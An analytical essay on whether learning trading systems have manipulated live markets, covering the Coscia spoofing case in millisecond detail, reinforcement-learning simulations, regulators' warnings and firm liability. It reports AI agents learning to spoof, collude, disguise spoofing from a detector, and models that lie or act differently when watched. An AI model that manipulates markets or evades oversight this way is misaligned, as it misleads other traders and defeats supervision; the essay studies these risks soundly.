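# Has Machine-Learned Market Manipulation Appeared in Live Markets?

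## Spoofing, learning systems and what would count as a case

Market manipulation is trading, or spreading information, in a way that gives other people a false picture of supply, demand or price. Spoofing, a well-known form in electronic markets, is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, so that others misread supply or demand. It is illegal in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

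Trading algorithms, programs that decide on or place orders, now do much of the trading in these markets. Most follow rules that a person wrote, but some learn from the results of their own trades. In simulated markets, a few of these have learned to spoof although nobody told them to. People disagree about whether any has done so in a real market without its designers intending it. Some say nobody has shown a case, and others think it is probably happening undetected. Still others think the question matters less than it seems, because the firm is responsible for its algorithm either way.

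### The order book, and one spoof in numbers

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, which lists the waiting buy and sell orders for an asset by price and size. A waiting order is a limit order, an offer to buy at no more than a stated price or to sell at no less. The highest price a waiting buyer will pay is the best bid, and the lowest a waiting seller will accept is the best offer. The gap between them is the spread. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which is matched with the best waiting order on the other side.

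Traders watch the waiting orders for hints about where the price will go. When far more is offered for sale than buyers are bidding for, many expect the price to fall and hurry to sell first. According to Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), spoofing works because traders mistake one-sided pressure in the book for a real shift in the number of buyers or sellers. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measures how trading varies with the tilt of the book, using Nasdaq data from April 2023. It defines the tilt as (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a), where V_b and V_a are the quantities waiting at the best bid and the best offer, and calls a book sell-heavy below −1/3 and buy-heavy above 1/3. In Apple's shares, market orders to sell arrived about 0.61 times a second when the book was sell-heavy and 0.06 times a second when it was buy-heavy. This correlation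 does not prove that a fake order would draw the same response as a real one.

A British enforcement case suggests that it does. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, fined the American trader Michael Coscia USD 903,176 for trades in oil futures during six weeks of 2011 (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2013). The regulator reconstructed one sequence to the millisecond. At the start, the best bid was 115.86 and the best offer was 115.88.

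| Milliseconds | What Coscia's program did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Placed a genuine order to buy 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 23 | Offered to sell 122 lots at 115.89 |
| 122 | Offered to sell 85 lots at 115.88 |
| 231 | Offered to sell 54 lots at 115.87 |
| 232–234 | Bought its 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled all 261 lots of sell orders |
| 294 | Placed a genuine order to sell 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 316–550 | Bid for 99, 88 and 122 lots at rising prices up to 115.86 |
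| 579 | Sold its 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled all 309 lots of buy orders |

In under a quarter of a second, 261 lots had appeared for sale at falling prices, in a market where the average order showed 2 lots. Sellers who could have waited for 115.88 took 115.86. The program then reversed the trick to sell what it had bought. It gained two cents a barrel on 17 contracts of 1,000 barrels each, or USD 340. Coscia's program often repeated the pattern hundreds of times in a day, and over the six weeks he netted USD 279,920. The FCA called the conduct layering, which is spoofing with several orders at different prices.

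The danger for a spoofer is that somebody trades with the fake order. Coscia's program dealt with that by cancelling all the remaining large orders as soon as any part of one traded, while a partial trade in the small order triggered no such cancellation. In Brent crude, the main product, 0.1% of his large orders traded in full, compared with 44.5% of the small ones.

### Why cancelling proves little

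Cancelled orders don't give spoofers away, because nearly all traders cancel nearly all their orders. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021) report in *Algos gone wild* that traders in US stock markets cancel 97% of orders before the orders are filled. In 2013, US regulators found that 90% of orders disappeared within one second.

Much of this comes from market makers, firms that post a bid and an offer at the same time and earn the spread between them. A market maker's quote goes stale the moment news arrives or a related price moves. If the firm is slow to withdraw it, a better-informed trader will "pick it off" by trading at the old price. So the firm cancels and reposts its quotes on both sides of the book at every relevant change. In Khomyn and Putniņš's model, the expected number of messages per trade is two for each relevant piece of news between trades, plus two for reposting after the trade.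 With fifty price-relevant updates per trade, an honest market maker sends 102 messages for each trade. The firm also has to repeat its quotes on several exchanges. The average US stock traded on about two exchanges in 1998 and on ten by 2018.

Khomyn and Putniņš compared actual message counts in 2018 with those their model predicts for honest market making, and 17% of observations exceeded the prediction. They suggest using the gap to choose what to investigate, which seems about right because a high count is only a reason to look further.

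Planning to cancel an order from the start does not by itself distinguish a spoofer from an honest trader. *Duplicated Orders, Swift Cancellations, and Fast Market Making in Fragmented Markets* (Degryse, De Winne and colleagues, 2025) followed individual traders in 91 European stocks across four venues. Fast traders posted the same order on several venues, intending only one to trade, and cancelled the copies once it did. On average, a trade on one venue led the trader to cancel orders on the others equal to 59% of the amount traded. These traders planned to cancel most of what they posted, but each copy, while it stood, was a real offer by someone who wanted to buy or sell at that price. Coscia's large orders, by contrast, were on the opposite side of the market from the trade he wanted.

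US law draws a similar line. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a trader spoofs by placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades (quoted in *United States v. Coscia*, 2017, on Justia). Read literally, that might cover a duplicated order. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, has said in guidance that cancelling as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing (reproduced in a court document on Justia).

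Telling spoofing from legitimate trading can take years, even when the traders are human and can be questioned. In the Upper Tribunal's *Lopez Gonzalez Sheth Urra v The FCA* (2025), three bond-futures traders at the bank Mizuho accepted the regulator's record of their orders and cancellations on 233 occasions in the summer of 2016. They argued that the large orders were part of legitimate strategies, one for discovering information and one for hedging ahead of expected business. The tribunal sat for fourteen days and tested whether each strategy was plausible and whether the trading fitted it. It found deliberate market abuse, nine years after the trading took place.

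### Systems that predict and systems that choose

"AI trading" covers two kinds of program that differ a good deal in what they could learn. A predictive system takes in recent prices and order-book data and produces a forecast, such as that a share will rise slightly in the next minute. Its developers train it on recorded prices and score it on accuracy. Separate code, which may well be handwritten, turns the forecast into orders. The program's output doesn't affect prices during training, so the program cannot learn that an order can move the price.

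Mizuta's *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) tested whether a trading program would learn to manipulate a market on its own. The program was a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate strategies and keeps the profitable ones. In a simulated market where its trades moved prices, it settled on a manipulative strategy. It did not find manipulation when Mizuta removed price impact, the change in price that an order itself causes, as happens when developers test a strategy on historical data. A program can learn that moving prices is profitable only if its training includes price changes caused by its own orders, whether in a simulator, in live trading or in records of its earlier orders.

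Systems that choose their own orders usually do so by reinforcement learning, training in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earned more reward. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, built a small one, and its loop is easy to follow:

1. The program reads its situation. Does it hold stock? Would selling now meet its profit target? Does it have orders waiting?
2. It picks an action from a short list, such as buying at once, bidding slightly below the market, selling, cancelling or doing nothing. Early in training the choice is close to random.
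3. Other traders react, and the market moves or stays put.
4. The program receives a reward, which is a number: the dollars gained or lost when it closes a position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.
5. It revises its estimate of how good that action was in that situation and returns to the first step, now a little more likely to pick actions with high estimates.

The estimate in the last step has a standard form:

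Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The value of action *a* in situation *s* is the immediate reward R plus the value V of each situation s′ that may follow, weighted by its probability P and reduced by a discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less. Including these future values makes spoofing learnable. A bid that never trades earns nothing and incurs a message charge, so a program that counted only immediate reward would stop placing such bids. But if these bids tend to come before a better selling price while the program holds stock, the profit on the sales raises the bids' estimated value over many repetitions. The calculation does not distinguish profit earned because good news arrived from profit earned because other traders misread the book.

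### Programmed, tuned and learned manipulation

Suppose that a regulator finds a trading algorithm spoofing a real market. The behaviour could have got there in three ways.

Manipulation is programmed when a person has specified it in the code or ordered it. Coscia, for example, designed his strategy and commissioned the software, and the programmer testified about his instructions at the US trial. According to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, a law firm's summary of the appeal, Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump the market".

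Tuned manipulation arises when a search over the settings of a hand-written strategy picks manipulative ones. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) provides a mathematical example. It involves a schedule that anyone could write by hand: buy at one steady rate for some number of steps, then sell everything at another steady rate before time runs out. The only two settings are the buying rate and the moment to switch. In the paper's model, an order's lasting effect on the price grows with its size to the power 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only 1.26 times as far. Ten small purchases in a row therefore raise the price about eight times as far as one sale of the whole amount lowers it. If trading costs are low enough, the most profitable schedule buys slowly on the way up and sells fast near the top, a pattern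 known as a pump-and-dump. Tsaknaki and colleagues were looking for manipulation, but a developer who searched the same two settings for profit alone would find the same schedule.

In learned manipulation, a system acquires the behaviour through training, without anyone having specified or intended it. The clearest examples come from simulations such as Byrd's, where the program had only the ordinary actions listed above and combined them into a spoof; a version that could not place passive bids or cancel orders never did. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) falls outside this group because its learner had ready-made actions called "manipulative buy" and "manipulative sell". The learner found out when spoofing was profitable, but a person had already specified how to spoof. A firm that did the same would be running programmed manipulation with learned timing.

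There is no sharp line between tuned and learned manipulation, since an automatic search for profit produces both. In practice, they differ in how easily a person can understand the result. If the search has chosen just two settings, a person can recognize a pump-and-dump by looking at them. A large neural network can't be read this way, and its strategy may become visible only in the orders it sends.

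### Tacit collusion is something else

Writers on algorithms in finance often discuss manipulation together with tacit collusion, in which traders or sellers hold back from competing without any agreement or communication. For example, two market makers' algorithms might both learn that narrowing the spread sets off a price war, and so both keep it wide. Customers then pay more than they should, but every quote is genuine, anyone may trade on it, and the order book accurately shows what the two firms will accept. Manipulation, unlike collusion, requires a false signal and can be carried out by one trader alone.

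Manipulation and collusion can occur together. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas found in their model that when two market makers train their algorithms while trading against each other, the algorithms can learn to coordinate their spoofing, with one taking advantage of the other's false signals. Algorithms that only learn to keep prices high are evidence that learning systems can find harmful strategies nobody asked for, but they are not cases of learned manipulation.

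### What a confirmed case needs

A confirmed case of learned manipulation in a live market has to meet four conditions:

1. The system placed orders in a real market.
2. The pattern of those orders meets a recognised definition of manipulation.
3. There is proof that the pattern came from training.
4. There is proof that nobody specified it or knowingly accepted it.

The first condition rules out every simulation, however realistic.

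The most usable yardstick for manipulation is *Article 12 Market manipulation*, part of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so it can apply to a pattern of orders without anyone first settling what a program "intended". The US definition of spoofing includes intent, which raises a separate difficulty about liability. An annex to the same EU law, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), lists indicators of manipulation but states that they do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. Tsaknaki and colleagues use "price manipulation" in a different sense, taken from earlier finance theory, to mean any round trip that starts and ends with no holdings and makes money on average through its own price impact. Such a trade need not send the kind of false signal that the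 regulation describes.

The third condition requires evidence from inside the firm, such as code with no instruction to spoof, saved versions of the system from before and after the pattern appeared, or a retraining run that reproduces the pattern. Order records alone are not enough, because a programmed spoof and a learned one can look identical in them.

Proving the fourth means showing that nobody intended the spoofing. Investigators would have to know who chose the reward and the list of actions, what the developers expected, and how they responded to odd patterns or compliance alerts. A firm that notices its system spoofing and leaves it running has accepted the spoofing, whatever its origin. Merely expecting the system to spoof may be enough to disqualify a case. Byrd did nothing to steer the program towards spoofing, but he predicted before the experiment that it would spoof. A trading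 firm that recorded the same prediction and then ran the program in a real market could hardly call the result unintended.

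## The view that no case has been shown: what regulators have said

On this view, nobody has produced a case of machine-learned manipulation in live markets. People who hold it can accept that such manipulation is possible and may already have happened. They can point out that regulators can reconstruct a trader's orders to the millisecond, as the FCA did with Coscia. A real case would also be the most persuasive evidence for an official seeking new powers over AI trading, so if officials still talk only about what could happen, they probably have no case to report.

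Officials at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, have discussed AI several times. In a 2024 speech at Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall asked whether firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. The FPC itself warned about manipulation a year later.

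### The warning about manipulation

In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the FPC considered a future in which advanced trading models act with more autonomy. Such a model might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. It might also learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and act to make stress more likely. Reinforcement learning could produce this behavior without anyone planning it, as it produced spoofing in Byrd's simulation.

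The committee then wrote that "collusion or other forms of market manipulation" might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness". The reasons it gave were that some models can keep learning while they interact with other participants, and that people often find it hard to explain why a model produced a particular output.

This is very close to a description of learned manipulation, but as a possibility, not an event. The committee also thought such systems were rare, writing that autonomous AI-based trading models did "not yet appear to be in widespread production". Firms trading by algorithm in the busiest markets were using established techniques, such as decision trees, to improve the predictions their strategies use. Mizuta's experiment suggests that systems that only predict are unlikely to learn manipulation. A few autonomous systems could still have been in use, though,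 and manipulation learned by any one of them would count as a case.

The FPC's wording treats collusion as a kind of manipulation, which blurs the difference between the two. Hall's more recent remarks raise the same difficulty. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports him as saying that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning others' willingness to trade. He was again describing what could happen. Even a confirmed case of collusion would not establish whether the agents had sent false signals.

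Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, appears to be an exception. He reportedly said there was evidence of high-frequency trading machines starting to cooperate. If he did, he went further than the Bank's officials, because he was describing something already under way. But a reported remark is weak evidence, and cooperation alone would not be a case of learned manipulation.

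### Why most of the recent warnings are about herding

Since then, the Bank has concentrated on a different danger, herding, in which many participants make the same trade at the same time. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected the charge and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the work on trading agents would focus on herding.

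Herding can do great damage without any manipulation. Suppose twenty funds use similar models that signal a sale after a 3% fall. When the price falls that far, all twenty sell at once and push it down further. Each fund intends to sell what it offers, so the order book accurately reflects supply.

This was also Breeden's main point about trading when she spoke at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, at the end of June 2026. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts. She used "agents" to mean systems that pursue goals with much less human supervision than ordinary trading algorithms. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) describes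 the remarks as a warning and mentions no case of AI agents triggering a meltdown.

Central Banking's *Agentic AI's 'step change' poses systemic cyber risks* reports that Breeden's "most proximate" worries about AI and financial stability concerned cyber resilience, not trading. Breeden (2026) opened *Agents of change* with the speed of technical progress. She said the length of software tasks that the latest models could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019, and about every four months by 2024. She told the audience to be ready for further surprises.

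Two of her other remarks are closer to the subject of manipulation. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, as quoted in FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*, and she thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. A real case of learned manipulation would have helped her argument here. She also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when somebody is watching, according to a Chinese-language report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026). If trading agents behaved like that, a firm could not rely on an agent's own account of its orders. But she was describing AI models in general, not reporting that one had manipulated a market.

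The remedies under discussion are also meant for crashes. 信報財經新聞 reports that the Bank and its partners were considering circuit breakers and emergency switches, which would limit or halt trading across a whole market if malfunctioning models caused a collapse. Price movements as small as the ones Coscia exploited would not trigger these safeguards.

The simulation work has a similar limit. *Project Logos* (2026), a page from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, describes the main public project. The BIS is building a simulated financial market with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will act as portfolio managers in this market. Researchers will compare the agents' decisions with those of simulated managers that follow fixed rules. They want to know how the agents interpret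 information, divide money among assets and respond to constraints, and what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

Those are decisions about what to own. Spoofing happens later, when a trader or program decides how to place the orders that carry them out. Whatever Project Logos finds about herding would therefore reveal little about spoofing. The project was still under way in June 2026, and because it is a simulation, it cannot supply a live case.

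### The incidents of November 2026

One of the Bank's statements refers to actual events. In the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) wrote that "recent incidents" had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and when several interact. Aligning an agent means making it pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

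This sentence does not confirm a case of machine-learned manipulation, because the summary does not name the incidents or connect them with manipulative trading. The committee discussed them alongside the growing abilities of AI agents and openly available models, and concluded that these developments were making cyber and operational risks more prominent. An agent that escapes its operator's control shows that unintended behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but not that an agent has learned to mislead other traders.

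The same summary shows that the committee will name the cause of a market movement when it has evidence for one. The committee reported that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had contributed to the rise in French government bond yields, citing market intelligence (what the Bank learns from talking to market participants). This is some evidence that the Bank would report manipulation by AI agents if it found any. But central banks watch for events like a rise in a country's borrowing costs rather than a spoof in a single futures contract.

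The committee also had a reason to expect few cases. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee judged firms were still making only limited use of autonomous agents in functions on which the financial system depends. The same article describes 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including testing and incident management, set out by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators. These practices are recommendations to firms and provide no evidence about whether an agent has already manipulated a market.

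### How much the silence is worth

Hearing nothing from a regulator is evidence against a case only to the extent that the regulator would have noticed one and said so. A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that somebody starts out thinking it as likely as not that a case has occurred. Let d be the chance that the regulator would have noticed it, and s the chance that, having noticed, the regulator would have announced it by now. If there has been a case, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − ds. If there has been none, silence is certain, leaving aside false alarms. After hearing nothing, the person should put the probability of a case at

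(1 − ds) / (2 − ds)

If d and s are both 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to about 16%. If d is 0.2 and s is 0.5, it falls only to about 47%. These values are only illustrations, because nobody has measured d or s for learned manipulation. But the second pair is probably closer to the true values for the Bank of England, given what it looks for and how it responds.

In 2025 the FPC listed four kinds of source for monitoring AI in financial markets: a survey of firms, intelligence from supervisors and market participants, data on measures such as volatility and positions, and outside research. A spoof that lasts a fraction of a second would hardly register in data on volatility, and the Bank of England acknowledged that the effects of AI might not be immediately apparent in the information it usually examines. The survey and the intelligence depend on what firms know, but the committee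 warned about behaviour that a firm's managers might not be aware of and so could not report.

Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. His statement covers only risks that threaten the financial system as a whole, and a program that had taught itself Coscia's method would fall far short of that, though the statement may be the nearest thing to an official denial. Hall also said that if the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators, so the public might not hear about it until much later.

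Enforcement is also slow, as the Mizuho case showed. If a learning system had started spoofing in 2025, an investigation could easily still be under way at the end of 2026.

The Bank's statements about threats to the whole financial system cannot establish what the authorities that police individual traders have found. In the UK that policing is mainly the FCA's job, and American and European regulators have their own investigators and records. Bank officials took learned manipulation seriously enough to warn about it, but in their public warnings they have described it as a risk without reporting a case.

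## The view that it is probably happening unseen, or soon will be

Silence from regulators carries little weight if they could not have noticed a case. People who suspect that learned manipulation is already under way start from that point and add an argument about incentives:

1. Manipulation pays.
2. Learning systems find what pays.
3. Such systems are entering real markets.
4. Regulators and firms built their surveillance, the monitoring of orders and trades for abuse, around human intent. It would miss manipulation that nobody intended, or mistake it for something else.

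If all of this is true, some system has probably learned to manipulate a market without anyone noticing. But hardly anyone defends the whole argument in print. Most people who seem to support it either say only that learned manipulation could happen or predict something else.

### Who claims what

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, has made one of the firmest forecasts. He told Risk.net, in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, that "supercharged manipulation" was likely. He argued that manipulation is already common and that the people who do it will pick up the latest tools, so we would be "foolish not to expect to see intentional manipulation enhanced by AI". Such intentional manipulation is still programmed manipulation, because a trader who uses AI to design a better spoof has chosen to spoof.

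In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) first discussed malicious people using AI, then said it was "also possible" for trading algorithms to arrive at manipulation that nobody had specified. To show that this could happen, he cited his own group's work, in which an AI whose only objective was profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published reference price.

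Much of the press coverage stems from the work of Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. With Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, they simulated markets in which reinforcement-learning traders learned to hold back from competing with one another. In late 2023, the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reported Dou's view that Wall Street had not yet had a scandal over AI-powered abuses, but that the threat was palpable. Goldstein said in the same article that the researchers wanted to know whether something like AI collusion "might be happening or could happen" in financial markets.

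Dou and Goldstein have since described their results with different degrees of confidence. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou called the study a first step in examining whether the concerns were "real and pressing". Goldstein said it "confirms" the concerns of Congress and regulators about AI-driven manipulation. The study confirms them only in the sense that the mechanism works in a simulated market.

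Goldstein (2026) went further in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, presented at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum. He argued that experiments on algorithms are a good guide to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, has no awareness of whether it is in a laboratory. That removes one worry about experiments, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in ways that change what the algorithm learns. However, he wrote only of the "likely deployment" of reinforcement learning, and said researchers had no data on which traders use which algorithms.

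Officials have been about as cautious. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a February 2025 speech about hypothetical scenarios that AI agents told to maximize profits "may converge" on coordinated manipulation. *Trading bots are evolving*, Butler's article for Euronews, reports that a spokesperson for ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, called manipulation by AI bots a realistic concern but had no "specific information or statistics on this already happening". Butler also describes a scenario in which AI-run social media accounts talk up a company while an investor's automated adviser profits, without the investor knowing about the scheme. Alessio Azzutti, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow, told her this was still a hypothesis. He said cruder schemes were going on in crypto markets, but the people behind those deploy bots to mislead.

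*AI trading bots learn market manipulation without being taught*, an article in the newsletter The Deep View, comes closest to making the full argument. It describes the Wharton simulations accurately and then concludes that AI manipulation "could already be happening at scale", but it gives no example from a real market.

### What trading firms are worried about

Some indirect evidence comes from the trading industry. In Zero Hedge's *'Relatively Simple' AI Trading Bots Naturally Collude To Rig Markets*, which reproduces Bloomberg's reporting, Dou said that some quantitative trading firms, which he did not name, had expressed interest in clear rules for AI-powered trading. He said they worry that regulators could tell them they were doing something wrong even though "it's not their intention."

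The account is second-hand and mentions no incident, so it is weak evidence that manipulation has occurred. The firms may have seen their own systems misbehave, but they may also have been planning systems they had not yet switched on, or have wanted legal certainty, as firms usually do. The account is better evidence that some firms consider an unintended violation possible, which would make it harder for them to claim that a later one was unintended.

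### How simulations turned into events

Some readers will have come across flat statements that AI systems already manipulate markets. Several of these lead back to simulations.

Fishman (2025), in *Rewiring Trading Markets*, is an example from the legal press. Todd Fishman, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, wrote in the New York Law Journal that AI systems "are learning to manipulate markets autonomously". As support, he cited a recent study in which trading algorithms had discovered manipulation as an "optimal investment strategy". The link leads to Mizuta's 2020 paper, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*

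Mizuta's program never traded in a real market and would not have been useful in one. It learned a fixed list of 800 decisions to buy, sell or do nothing, fitted to one simulated market that replayed with the same traders every time, and it had no rule for responding to new prices. Mizuta wrote that he did not intend the model for actual markets, and that he had run the experiment only once, which was enough to show that such learning was possible.

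Mizuta's abstract mentions the simulation in one sentence and the "optimal investment strategy" in the next. Fishman repeated the phrase but mistakenly omitted the simulation. Later in the article, he did say that a different study used simulations, but he presented it as an example of a system developing manipulative strategies, when what he described was agents colluding.

Specialists make the same mistake. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) wrote that agentic AI "leads to criminal behaviors" in finance, including market manipulation, and cited Mizuta among others. Later, they reviewed several studies of spoofing, named the simulators used in two of them, and concluded that spoofing by AI agents "arises often" and disrupts other market participants. Researchers had set up these studies to investigate spoofing, so the results cannot show how often it arises in real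 trading. Byrd, whose own program learned to spoof in a simulation, certainly knew where the evidence came from, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would not.

The general press treated the Wharton work similarly. Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) opens with a "regulator's nightmare" in which hedge funds unleash bots on stock and bond exchanges and the bots collude. The scene is imagined but written in the present tense, and the word "simulations" first appears in the third paragraph. The Post Millennial's later article, *AI bots collude on their own to rig markets, fix pricing*, mentions simulation in its text but not in its headline, and adds that the researchers made no claims about bots already trading on Wall Street.

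The researchers' own wording may have contributed. In 2023, Knowledge at Wharton quoted a version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that said AI-powered trading "has significantly impacted capital markets". Another version says only that it "has the potential to fundamentally reshape" them.

These articles also mislabeled collusion as manipulation. The study they reported covered only collusion, so it would not have shown learned manipulation even on a real exchange. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects even to the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of it and its variants in a paper whose abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent". His objection is partly about vocabulary, since tacit collusion by definition involves no agreement. A later paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji does cover manipulation.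 Its traders learned to push a price up together and sell to trend-followers, but again only in a simulation.

### How strong the argument is

None of this misreporting refutes the argument. Its premises could be true even if nobody had ever written a careless headline about them.

Supporters of this view could make more of the difference between a human spoofer's incentives and a learning system's. A human spoofer has to weigh the profit against the risk of punishment, which can be severe. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over schemes in precious metals and US Treasuries. A learning system is trained only to increase its reward. If that reward is trading profit, and no developer has added a penalty for manipulation, the threat of a fine years later has no effect on training.

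Learning systems find profitable manipulation only under some conditions. In the pump-and-dump model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, profitable manipulation was always available. Their reinforcement-learning program found it when prices were moderately volatile but failed when volatility was high, because random price movements obscured the effect of its own orders. In the model of Cartea and colleagues, a learning market maker spoofs more often when it is more willing to hold a large inventory of the asset, whose price might move against it. A firm with strict inventory limits might therefore see little spoofing even from a system capable of learning it.

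The claim that systems capable of learning manipulation are entering markets often rests on a broad use of the term "AI". Wellman was confident that cutting-edge AI was pervasive in trading, but said nobody outside the firms could gauge its exact extent or nature. A program that only forecasts prices counts as cutting-edge AI but is unlikely to learn manipulation.

The claim about surveillance fits collusion better than spoofing. In Rogelberg (2025), *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Goldstein complained that regulators look for communication between colluding traders, which algorithms do not need. A lone spoofer does not need to communicate either, but the FCA could still set out Coscia's trades from the record of his orders. A program that taught itself to spoof would leave the same kind of record. Investigators might well catch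 it but assume that somebody had programmed it to spoof, so a learned spoof seems more likely to be misclassified than missed.

A spoof that is hard to detect may also be less profitable. Wellman told the Senate committee that in his studies, evading detection weakened the manipulation, though he could not be sure this would always hold. Kurshan and colleagues describe an extreme case from another simulation, in which a model had learned to disguise its spoofing as market making. When researchers trained it against a spoofing detector, it ended up as an honest market maker. To the extent that this holds in live markets, people who argue that manipulation is happening unseen cannot assume both that it is very profitable and that surveillance misses it.

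Doubts like these compound quickly because the argument needs all three premises: that manipulation is profitable, that learning systems will find it, and that those systems are in the market. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which is barely more likely than not. If just one of them has a 40% chance instead, the result drops to about 26%. Manipulation might still be happening if a premise were false, but this argument would no longer be a reason to think so.

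A good reply is that one case is enough. If 200 suitable systems are trading and each has a 1% chance of having learned to manipulate, the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 systems it is about 18%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the number of suitable systems, which nobody outside the firms knows. The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent. If every firm trains its systems on recorded prices, which do not respond to a system's orders, the same obstacle keeps all of them from learning to manipulate, and 200 systems are little more likely than one to produce a case.

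Poor surveillance is a reason not to be reassured by a lack of reported cases, but it does not make that lack evidence of manipulation. In the earlier calculation for the Bank of England, if the regulator had no chance of noticing a case, the lack of reports would leave the probability at its starting value of 50%.

### What the view predicts

Anyone who says that machine-learned manipulation is probably happening, rather than only that no case has been shown, is committed to predictions about what is inside trading firms. Several of these predictions could be checked.

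If this view is correct, an independent team that examined the learning systems at many firms should find at least one that spoofs with no instruction to do so in its code. The spoofing should begin after the system is first deployed or retrained, without any new instruction from a manager. It should fade if the system loses the ability to cancel orders or if a penalty for spoofing is added to its reward. Cases should also become more common as more firms let systems learn from their own trades. If thorough audits kept finding nothing while the number of such systems grew, the view would become hard to defend.

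The claim that it will happen soon is harder to check, because "soon" has no date. Dou called the threat palpable in 2023. In 2026, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* still described what AI speculators "could" do, as did Hall in remarks Jakubowski reported that November. This counts slightly against anyone who expected a public case by now, but not against anyone who expects one by 2030.

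## The view that the firm answers either way

Some people think it matters little whether a case of learned manipulation has already occurred. In their view, the firm should answer for a spoof whether a programmer wrote it or the program learned it, because the firm connected the program to the market and stood to keep the profits.

This view is partly a claim about what the law should be and partly a claim about what it already is. It describes the law in the European Union and the United Kingdom fairly well, but it describes US law less well, because the US ban on spoofing depends on somebody's intent.

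### Choosing the complex model

Hall made the argument in his 2024 speech at Exeter. He imagined neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades, and discussed how a manager could keep control of one. A common method is to build a simplified version that people can understand. But subtly different networks can share the same simplified version, so a manager who understands only that version doesn't know what the network will do.

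Hall concluded that a manager cannot excuse a bad outcome by saying that the network differed from its simplified version. The manager could have used a simpler model but chose the complex one. If the difference between the two causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility".

This argument works only if a simpler model was available, and Hall described one. A firm can use deep learning to search for trading signals and then build them into a conventional algorithm, which is easier to predict. A firm that instead lets the network place the orders presumably expects to earn more, and it accepts the added risk when it makes that choice.

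In that passage he was discussing unpredictable behavior in general. Later in the speech he applied the same principle to rule-breaking, saying the trading manager would be responsible if an algorithm broke the rules and caused harm. He suggested that firms train their systems on the regulators' rule book and test whether a system has learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. These were his personal views about future systems, and he did not go through the law that would apply.

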